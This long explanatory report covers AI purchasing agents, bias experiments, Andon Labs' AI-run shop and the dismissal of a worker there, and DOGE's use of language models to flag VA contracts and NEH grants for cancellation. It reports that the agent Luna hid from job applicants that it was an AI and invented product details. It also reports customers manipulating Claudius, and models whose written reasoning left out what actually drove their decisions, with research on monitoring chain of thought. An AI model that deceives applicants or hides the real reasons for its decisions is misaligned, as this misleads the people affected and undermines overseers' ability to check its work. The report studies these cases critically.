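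GPT-4o chose a product labeled "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time when prices were equal, but stopped choosing it once it cost 1.6% more. A simple count of choices at equal prices would not have shown how small a price difference outweighed the label.

An agent that responds to a claim such as "10,000 customers" is not necessarily making a mistake, because a large customer base is some evidence of quality. The clearest effect of wording came from two statements of the same fact, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The first was worth 22.3% more than the second with GPT-4o, but the wording made no difference with Llama 3.3 70B.

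Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. Average market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the buying. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points.

Sales language can also lead an agent to buy something unsuitable. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose between software tools whose listings differed in one respect. The models chose a tool more often when its listing praised it, and sometimes the chosen tool's limit was too low for the task.

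### Newer models

Most of these models are now old, but *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including the GPT-5.6 family, in nine simulated marketplaces. Each task had a single best product. Agents saw the same catalogue twice, once presented neutrally and once with eight common sales techniques, such as paid placement and costs shown only late in the purchase. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time with neutral presentation and 17.3% of the time with the sales techniques.

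At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product every time in the neutral version of a general shop. It did so 63.3% of the time with paid placement alone, and 75% of the time with a ranking that favoured other products. With all eight techniques, it bought the best product 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90% of the time at high effort.

Extra reasoning did not help in a larger shop with 2,112 products. There, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort made the best purchase in 90% of neutral trials but in none of the 50 trials with sales techniques. In every failure, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results.

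In a separate test, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. In the new slot, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Allouah and colleagues had found that a "Sponsored" label lowers sales when the position is held fixed, but a real advertiser gets both the label and a better position, and the position can outweigh the label.

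### Purchasing by companies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from consumer shopping, but companies buy repeatedly, negotiate terms and have rules about whom they may buy from. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that a model's provider was a better predictor of which side gained than its capability was. Buyers using Alibaba's Qwen models captured between 52.7% and 91.4% of the surplus. A company's choice of model for its purchasing department may therefore affect how well it does in negotiations.

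*Business Arena* (2026) is closer to ordinary procurement. It has 965 offers from 831 suppliers, and an agent has to learn from past deliveries how reliable each supplier is. It tests competence while many things change together, so it can't isolate the effect of one feature.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varies one thing at a time. An agent has to buy from a certified vendor, and the researchers add a message that pushes it towards a cheaper, uncertified one. The message might be a rumour that audits never happen, a report that another office got away with it, or an order from the procurement manager. This design is useful for testing how agents respond to authority, because a rumour and a manager's order may have the same effect on an agent even though only the order comes from someone in charge, and even the manager may have no right to waive a regulation.

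### What stated reasons leave out

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the usual starting point for research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects its decisions. Chen and colleagues inserted hints into questions and, when a hint influenced the answer, checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the reasoning rarely did.

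The same paper describes a 2026 experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, small programs that read a model's internal state. Before the model began writing its reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would use a hint as accurately as a monitor that read the complete text. This suggests that much of the hint's influence was in place before the explanation began.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for factors that affected models' decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions but that the models often did not mention. The researchers' system suggests factors that might matter, then creates two versions of each application that differ only in one factor. It counts how often the decision flips in each direction. If the flips clearly favour one version, and the model cites the factor in no more than 30% of those cases,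 the paper calls it an unverbalized bias.

In one test with 2,500 loan applications, researchers changed a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, it called the same level of debt insurmountable in one version and outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one application.

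### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that a model needs its written reasoning to solve sufficiently complex tasks, so a monitor can learn something from it. The evaluation group METR took a similar position on written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in its 2025 post *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

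Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to buy a product that was best on two equally important features, such as weight and battery life, and changed only which feature came first in the request. Of the products it inspected, the agent bought the one best on the first-mentioned feature in 45 of 50 trials with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. In its reasoning, it openly described the first feature as the user's priority. This was false, but anyone comparing the explanation with the request could have spotted the mistake.

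Cherep and colleagues also found that the factors in their agents' reasoning roughly matched the measured effects, although another model, GPT-4o, counted those factors. Many of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in one model did not count as hidden in others, because those models cited the factor often enough.

Models may acknowledge some types of influence more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern extends to purchasing, a reviewer who reads an agent's reasoning may learn about a suspicious message from a vendor but not about the effect of list order. The argument that complex tasks require written reasoning is also weaker here, since a model can probably choose among four similar quotes without writing anything down. Reading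 the reasoning is a good way to catch misread prices and invented priorities, but it can't rule out causes that the text doesn't mention.

### Two hundred awards

Suppose a manufacturer's agent awards 200 packaging orders among four suppliers. A is the cheapest, B delivers fastest, C has the fewest defects and D offers the best payment terms. They are about equally good overall. The software rotates the list so that each supplier appears in each position 50 times. The agent explains every award by citing the winner's real advantage. The results of this invented example are as follows:

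| Supplier | Awards when first | Awards when second | Awards when third | Awards when fourth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 24 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 53 |
| B | 23 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 50 |
| C | 23 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 49 |
| D | 22 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| All | 92 | 48 | 34 | 26 | 200 |

An auditor who read all 200 explanations would find no false statements, and the totals for each supplier look fair. The problem appears only in the bottom row, where the first position won 92 awards. Without position bias, each position would win about 50, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 12. Position therefore probably decided at least 40 or so of the awards. The table doesn't show which ones, so the auditor would have to replay individual cases to find out.

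If the software had listed the suppliers alphabetically every time, A would have won almost half the awards and D about an eighth. The agent would have cited price most often, and the manufacturer might have concluded that the agent was cost-conscious. The manufacturer could not have told from the records whether A won because of its low price or because it was listed first.

### Suppliers and auditors

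Supplier D would be unlikely to discover this from outside. It sees only its own rejections, and even if it had a legal right to reasons, the buyer might give only a true statement about A's price. Supplier D would learn more from how often suppliers in each list position win, but the buyer can calculate this only if its decision log records the list in the order the agent saw it.

Suppliers can also adapt to the agent by replying faster, paying for placement or testing different descriptions. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine sales sentences and found that the best one offset 13.3 percentage points more of a price premium than the average. This favours suppliers with the money to experiment, whether or not their products are better.

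The most useful records for the buyer's auditors are the exact list, each offer's arrival time, the wording and the model version, because auditors need these to replay old cases. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) swaps source names while keeping the content fixed, and the same method could show whether an agent favours a familiar supplier.

Replays also help with small samples. GPT-4o chose the first of two products in 56.3% of Buecheler and colleagues' trials. In 200 real awards, that would be about 113 to 87, which could easily be chance. An auditor would need roughly 500 awards for a good chance of detecting a bias that size, but can generate them by rerunning old cases in both orders. The analysis has to include list order, because an agent that always picks the first option will give each supplier half the awards when the order alternates, and so look indifferent between them.

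Auditors need to repeat the tests after the model or input format changes. Allouah and colleagues found that model updates can drastically change market shares. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model that outputs choice probabilities instead of text, and found that changing the input format raised the value of the same best-seller claim from 2.0% to 10.8%.

Some of the biases have simple remedies. A buyer that collects all bids before showing any to the agent removes the advantage of replying first. Wang suggests that tool registries put limits in separate fields, hide sales text from agents and randomise the order. Randomising is fairer to suppliers over many purchases, but the buyer's awards still depend partly on chance.

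Li and colleagues gave their agent a fixed written specification of the request and a tool for checking, before buying, whether it had searched enough. In the large shop, this raised the rate of best purchases from 0% to 80%. With similar advice in the prompt, the rate was only 13.3%. In the smaller shop, the agent took 2.6 times as long with the specification and tool.

Human approval of individual orders would probably not catch a position bias. In *Flowr* (2026), a system for supermarket chains, an agent weighs suppliers on quality history, reliability and price, and a person reviews its draft purchase orders. A reviewer in that role could reasonably approve all 200 awards in the example, because each has a true and sensible justification. The buyer also needs someone accountable for checking the awards as a group, with the authority to change how the agent receives its bids.

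## A shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. An agent named Luna buys the stock, sets the prices and manages the staff, whereas the buying agents in the experiments described above spent little or no real money and managed nobody. In August the shop dismissed a worker, and news outlets in several countries reported that an AI had fired a person. According to Andon Labs, its staff raised the matter with Luna, corrected Luna's first answer and carried out the dismissal.

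### What Luna controls

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the premises and left Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it", according to a launch post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access. Its instructions were to open a shop and make a profit. According to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours and commissioned a mural. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. It communicates by email and phone, and watches the shop through security cameras.

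People do the physical work, such as greeting customers and restocking shelves. They work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and is also the tenant. In its launch post, the company promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone, then added "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

The shop's website calls it San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner". In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna answers "technically yes" to the question of whether it can fire employees. Luna could recommend a dismissal, but the workers were employees of Andon Labs, and only Andon Labs could end their contracts. A worker who relied on the website would have been wrong about who their employer was.

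Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Andon Labs has said its managers intervene only if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. Some decisions came close to meeting that condition. Luna once approved a schedule of seven consecutive working days, which can require premium pay in California, and Andon Labs would have been liable for any penalty. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) also reported unequal pay. With so few workers, a pay gap is weak evidence of a pattern, but the employer would still have to justify it.

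### Candles, eggs and rubber gloves

The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes how a reporter who visited in April found two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Nothing had a price tag. Customers had to ask Luna, the AI agent, for prices over a telephone handset at the checkout, and SFist suspected that Luna was making some of them up. Luna had also failed to schedule any staff for the opening day.

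Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, managed by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Mona set up the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of employees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

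Agents in simulated supply chains overordered partly because they gave too little weight to goods already on the way. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs has a simpler explanation for Mona's orders. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Once the record of an order has dropped out of that window, Petersson said, Mona can no longer take that order into account. That would explain the repeat orders of napkins but not the eggs, since a model with the full order history could still overlook the lack of a stove.

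Neither business was making money when figures were last reported. By May the café had taken about $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Ynetnews reports that the San Francisco shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in five months. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, blames Luna's leniency and lack of business intuition.

But the shop's balance is hard to interpret. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, which is nearly all of the $38,800 fall. Either sales covered almost all the wages, stock and fitting-out, or Andon Labs paid for some of these separately. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December, shows the shop's checkout screen with the unexplained figure "$26,247.21". If that is the remaining balance, it has fallen by roughly another $35,000.

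The losses are also weak evidence of how well an agent could run a shop that had to make money to stay open. SFist (2026) reported that the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) reported that the store lead, Felix Johnson, described the aim as seeing what goes wrong rather than pushing sales.

### False statements and cameras

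In a phone interview with NBC, Luna explained why a particular brand of tea suited the shop, although the shop does not sell tea. Minutes later it emailed a correction, saying that it tends to fabricate plausible details "under conversational pressure", according to Moneywise. This explanation sounds candid and may be right, but like any reason an agent states, it may not be the real one.

More seriously, Luna chose not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. The invented tea served no purpose, but this omission helped Luna staff the shop. It also kept applicants from knowing who would be managing them, which many would consider important.

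The employees worked in view of Luna's cameras. After Luna saw an employee using a phone during a quiet period, it updated the employee handbook. A human manager might well have done the same, though probably not after seeing it only once. The handbook became important later because Luna stopped applying rules it had written there.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote the handbook six days before hiring the worker the shop later dismissed. Its rules required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival would typically come around the fourth shift. Once, when working alone, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report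 by The Decoder.

Besides arriving late, the worker bought snacks with the company card after Luna had first approved the request and then refused it. Barmann (2026) recounts in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that another time, when the worker announced a second trip, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was minding the shop. Over several months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but never moved to end the contract.

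Andon Labs staff then told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning, which TechFeed describes as verbal and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes as formal. A staff member replied that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning.

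Luna went through the whole history only at that point. It recommended dismissal, citing lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and unreliability. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal. Luna had suggested dismissing the employee in a conversation, so a person had to conduct it, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

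### How an agent loses its own policy

Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but the text still existed, since Luna found it as soon as someone told it to look. An agent that runs for months produces far more text than fits in its context window, so it has to retrieve older material from storage. A late arrival did not prompt Luna to retrieve the handbook.

This probably explains Luna's leniency better than a soft temperament would. If Luna judged each late arrival without the handbook or a running total, it saw only a single lapse, which is easy to excuse. The rule depended on a count that Luna wasn't reliably keeping. A few lines of ordinary software could have kept the count and sent Luna the relevant rule after the third late arrival.

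The gap matters to workers as well as to the owner. Someone who is late 11 times without any formal record could reasonably conclude that the rule has lapsed. A colleague might receive a warning after three late arrivals only because the handbook was in Luna's context window that week. Nobody would have chosen to treat the colleague more harshly, and as with the packaging orders, Luna's explanations of the individual decisions might not reveal the inconsistency.

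A change of model may add to the inconsistency. SFist named Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Luna's model in April, and Stan still named it in August, but The Star named Claude Opus 4.8 as the model used for the dismissal. The screen in KQED's photograph reads "Claude Fable 5.2". So Andon Labs has evidently changed the model at least once while keeping the name. The model that wrote the attendance rule may not be the one that applied it, and a decision log that recorded only "Luna" would not show the difference.

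### Who decided

Only Andon Labs had the authority to end the worker's contract. It did so on Luna's recommendation, but its staff had to prompt Luna twice to get that recommendation. Without the first prompt, the worker would probably have kept the job for at least a while longer. After that prompt, Luna recommended a warning, and it recommended ending the contract only after the second.

The first prompt was also leading, since asking a manager whether an employee is really the right fit suggests that the answer is no. Barmann wrote that the people behind the project seemed to have led Luna to the decision, and the sequence of events supports that reading. Andon Labs partly concedes the point, writing that Luna "needed a nudge" and that this was a single event in which it had to remind the agent to act.

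Luna arguably deserves more of the credit or blame. When a human manager recommends a dismissal and the personnel department approves it, people still say that the manager fired the employee. Human managers also get nudges from their superiors. Luna wrote the rule, hired the worker, supervised them for months and assembled the grounds for dismissal. Andon Labs also says it had not been sure that current models would make such a recommendation. But Luna did not raise the problem, which a human manager in that position would normally have done.

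To test the recommendation, Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times with each of seven models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o recommended it in 20% of runs. More capable models were generally more consistent, but three runs are too few to establish consistency. A model that recommends dismissal half the time would still do so in all three runs one time in eight.

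These replays changed the model, so they show that Luna's verdict was not specific to one model. To find out how much its own staff influenced the result, Andon Labs would need to keep the model fixed and change the prompts. For instance, it could ask neutrally for a review of the shop's staffing or leave out the reminder about earlier warnings.

Human review was a weak safeguard here because people at the company were reviewing a conclusion they had helped to produce. They had raised the question, hinted at an answer and supplied the fact that changed Luna's mind. The reviewers had the time, information and power to refuse, and there is no sign of automation bias. If the worker had wanted to contest the decision, Luna's stated reasons would have been little help. They justify a dismissal, but most of them had been just as true some weeks earlier, so they don't explain why it came in August.

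The headlines left out much of this. The Star ran the story as "A real-life Terminator", although its article mentions the reminder and the real employer. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), states that the AI fired the worker and mentions human involvement in the final decision only further down. The entry's full title adds that the firing led to financial losses, but the shop was losing money for other reasons. The summary of Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* also contradicts its headline, reporting that humans carried out the decision. Someone who reads only the headline learns the name of the software but nothing about the employer, whom a dismissed worker would have to deal with.

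### A lenient manager

The dismissal was unusual for Luna. In an earlier report, Andon Labs found that Luna and Mona had approved all 26 leave requests and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. One of Luna's remaining employees told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and that his manager was "a damn near non-entity". He thought the dismissal was deserved and worried more about the shop's failure to make money. Other workers were less content, and Ynetnews quotes descriptions of working for Luna as "nauseating" and "disgusting".

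Luna was just as lenient when it looked for a replacement. It recommended hiring an applicant who had missed the first interview and whose frequent job changes it interpreted as broad experience. In replays across the seven models, all 21 runs recommended hiring this person. After Andon Labs reminded the models of how the last employee had behaved, 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them, as did 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs finally required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant did not get the job.

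A reminder changed what the models proposed, but most of them dropped the precaution when it became inconvenient. The fixed requirement worked because the outcome no longer depended on the agent's judgment.

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in Project Vend, an earlier experiment with Andon Labs in which a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly located two sellers of Dutch products when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk. But it was poor at refusing customers. Anthropic reported that they talked it into numerous discount codes, and that it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also sold some goods for less than they cost. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount because nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius praised the point, but it did not reliably learn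 from such mistakes.

In a second phase, Anthropic put another agent in charge of Claudius as a kind of chief executive. Discounts and giveaways fell, but refunds and store credits rose, so the supervising agent shared some of Claudius's weakness. Better tools made the business more profitable, though customers could still manipulate Claudius and some of its decisions were legally doubtful. When Andon Labs set up a similar vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the agent running it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot.

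The agent may not stay lenient. Lukas Petersson warned that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. The replays give his concern limited support because the more capable models recommended dismissal more consistently, though they may only have read the worker's record more carefully. In either case, a routine model update could replace a lenient agent with a stricter one without anyone having decided to change the company's employment policy.

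### Publicity and evidence

Barmann argues that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs, and admits that reporting on it helps the company. The argument has some merit. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and describes safety from human oversight as a mirage. Claiming the first firing by an AI is excellent advertising for that business. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that the shop had no customers and notes that the company announced in September that it was opening up its platform.

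Companies usually publish savings when they report on their own AI systems, but Andon Labs reported a forgotten handbook, an unhelpful first recommendation and its own part in correcting that recommendation. These disclosures make its account somewhat more credible, though a shop full of candles attracts as much attention as a profitable one would, and perhaps more. Independent visitors have confirmed the strange stock and the missing price tags, and a colleague confirmed the dismissal. The count of late arrivals and the exchanges with Luna come from the company, which chose what to report.

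The experiments also cause problems for people outside them. Willison objects that the café burdened outsiders such as suppliers and the police. The dismissed worker also lost a real job, regardless of the experiment's research value.

Even so, few employers would publish this much detail about how a dismissal came about, or rerun the decision with other models to see whether they gave the same answer. The shop is less useful as a guide to how such an arrangement would work elsewhere, because Andon Labs employs researchers who read Luna's conversations and it guarantees its workers' pay. A business that used a similar agent to manage staff would not have to do either. If nobody there was reading the logs, the forgotten rule might have stayed forgotten, or a more capable agent might have recommended a dismissal to an owner who approved it without review.

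## US government contracts and grants picked for cancellation by language models

Andon Labs explained publicly how its one dismissal came about. The US government was less open about two much larger sets of decisions. In the spring of 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used language models to pick veterans' health contracts and humanities grants for cancellation. President Trump had created DOGE by executive order that January, and Elon Musk ran it at the time. Another order in February gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants.

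The models only sorted entries and wrote a reason beside each one, so they were not agents in the full sense. People cancelled the contracts and grants, but it was unclear which people did so and what authority they had. A lawsuit eventually settled this for the grants. Members of Congress asked about the contracts but did not get a clear answer.

### Two passes through a contract

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, joined DOGE on 17 March 2025. By the next day he had written the first version of a tool to sort the contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), using an AI model to help write the code. The VA had about 76,000 contracts, so its staff would have had to read more than 2,500 a day to meet the deadline. Lavingia thought they needed software to do this, and that even then it was barely possible. ProPublica, an investigative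 news organisation, obtained the tool's code and the contracts it flagged.

The script cut each contract to its first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, and sent that text to an older OpenAI model that the VA already had a contract for. In the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it used the same text to classify the contract as "munchable" or not, Lavingia's word for a contract that the department could cancel. Both passes began with the same general instructions, so the first included instructions about munchable contracts and diversity programmes that were irrelevant to extracting details. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model.

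The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the model had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it copied an unrelated number from the page. The script didn't need a language model for this step because public databases already held the correct values. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have noticed the repeated figure.

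Lavingia says that VA staff later corrected the errors in the values. If so, those errors may have done little harm. But the model used the same few pages to judge whether a contract was "munchable", and that judgment could not be checked against any database.

### How "direct patient care" became a policy

The prompt instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and gave examples. It did not explain how the Department of Veterans Affairs works, which contracts the law requires, or how close to a patient a service has to be to count as direct support.

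The model usually protected only services close to direct patient care. A nurse who moves a patient with a ceiling lift depends on the lift, the technician who maintains it, and the internet connection used to report a fault. Each is perhaps a step further from the patient, but a hospital manager would probably protect them all because the nurse's work depends on them. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". In another case, it acknowledged that a service was essential for accurate medical records and billing, but flagged it anyway as administrative support. It also flagged a core part of the VA's own procurement system.

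Missing information also counted against a contract. For one contract, the model entered "not found" in every field but still classified the work as administrative and flagged the contract, which was for maintaining ceiling lifts at VA medical centres. Because the prompt exempted only certain kinds of work, the model could treat a lack of evidence as a reason to cancel, and cutting each document to its opening pages made such gaps more likely. Lavingia may not have intended this, but it resulted from how he combined the two steps.

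In about a third of its justifications, covering more than 500 contracts, the model wrote that VA employees could do the work themselves. The prompt listed tasks that the department could easily take over, but the model had no information about the VA's staffing. Lavingia acknowledged that the department could not recruit people to do the work because of a hiring freeze, and the administration also wanted to cut around 80,000 VA jobs. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies governments' use of AI, warned that bringing such tasks in-house could draw staff away from patients, whose care the prompt was supposed to protect.

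The prompt also told the model to flag contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), again without a definition. This instruction had little effect, probably because the first few pages of a contract rarely mention DEI.

Later changes to the prompt pushed the model toward flagging more contracts. Lavingia thinks one passage came from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the script was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly. A tool corrected only for missed contracts will tend to flag more and more, even if nobody has decided how many wrong flags are acceptable.

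### Who reviewed the list

Lavingia defends the tool as a way of sorting contracts before people looked at them. He says he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that no contract ended "without human review". He also says he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, similarly told ProPublica that decisions followed "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by employees, including senior leaders, contracting officials and the career experts responsible for each contract.

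But many people inside the VA said they could not see who made the final decision to end a contract. All of these accounts could be true. An expert might write a defence of a contract, send it to a superior and never find out who read it. The department could then fairly say that the expert had reviewed the contract, even though the expert had no power to save it. Putting the munchable contracts first could also have encouraged automation bias.

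Some evidence shows how the VA handled such lists before Lavingia arrived. One employee recalled having only a few hours to justify keeping a service. According to an internal email, a justification should be a single sentence of no more than 255 characters. Because the email predates Lavingia's tool, it does not show how staff treated his list. The limit was long enough for some explanations. The two sentences in the ceiling-lift contract that explain why the lifts matter total 190 characters. Explaining why a cancer research project needs a particular machine would be harder within the limit.

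The email is also vague about authority. It concerns a contract on a list that "they are considering directing us to terminate", without identifying "they".

It is hard to tell how much the tool influenced the cancellations. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, while Democratic members of a Senate committee counted 655. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list, including contracts to maintain a gene sequencing device, analyse blood samples and improve nursing care. These matches are weak evidence that the tool determined which contracts were cancelled, because if the department had cancelled 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been among the 2,000 that the tool flagged.

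The true number of matches could be much higher, because the VA never gave Congress a complete and accurate list of what it had cancelled. According to ProPublica, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King described a list they received in May as full of errors and asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

### One question to ChatGPT

DOGE began reviewing humanities grants in the same month. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums, archives and public education. Expert panels, agency staff and a council of private citizens normally review an application before the chair decides. On 12 March 2025, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had any experience of government, administering grants or judging humanities projects.

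Their method is known in detail because of a lawsuit, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes each step using emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

NEH staff had already rated the grants awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or "not applicable" by their connection to DEI and a few related subjects. Fox wanted to find more grants to end among those marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

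| Grant | ChatGPT's answer | Its explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | It celebrates historic architecture and culture |
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts | Yes | It shares cultural heritage |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | Yes | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced cities | Yes | It describes the industry's influence on officials |
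| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | It recognises the veterans' contributions |
| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | It focuses on veterans |

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have guessed that its user wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is possible, but the words "at all" in the prompt may be enough to explain its answers. Nearly every humanities project has some connection with culture, history or a group of people, so a model could often answer yes to the literal question. Asking again without those two words, or with a definition of DEI, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

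The two veterans' projects differed in more than the veterans' ethnicity, so they are not a controlled pair like the loan applications in the bias tests. But McMahon concluded that the Chinese American veterans' ethnicity accounted for the different answers, and ChatGPT's explanations support this conclusion.

The people involved did not agree on what DEI meant either. Fox testified that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, counted as DEI because it focused on a single race. Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, disagreed; he associated DEI with promoting a particular social or political view. The documentary would lose its grant under Fox's definition but probably keep it under McDonald's, while the Boston Pops recordings would probably keep theirs under both. ChatGPT applied the term much more broadly than either definition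 allowed.

The choice of definition mattered more because Congress had told the agency to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", and had told the chair to pay particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. A project could therefore lose its grant for a quality that Congress had asked the agency to look for.

### The acting chairman's signature

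Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the lists he sent to McDonald, who did not know that a chatbot had written them. On 1 April McDonald replied that there was no justification for ending a grant if the explanation made clear that the project had no DEI component. But he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

The day before, Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. Fox sent the cancellation notices from an email address outside the agency. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name, but he did not type the signature on the notices himself. NEH's chief information officer told one recipient that the agency's staff had not realised it was happening.

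The notices did not mention ChatGPT's explanations. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had complied. A scholar who received this letter would have been misled about why the grant was cancelled and who had made the decision.

ChatGPT's answers may also have mattered less than they appear to in the spreadsheets. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT meant cancellation. But DOGE also cancelled about nine in ten of the grants without a DEI label. Its cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, of which 1,057 had the label and about 420 did not. Only about 40 of the grants awarded under Biden survived.

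McMahon found that the 1,057 labelled grants ended because of the label alone, but these totals suggest that most of them would still have ended if ChatGPT had answered no. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to end grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

Nobody involved could carry out a proper human review. Fox and Cavanaugh had taken the power to decide, but knew little about the projects and were in a hurry. McDonald could see that some of the explanations made no sense, but could not overrule DOGE.

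### The ruling and the government's arguments
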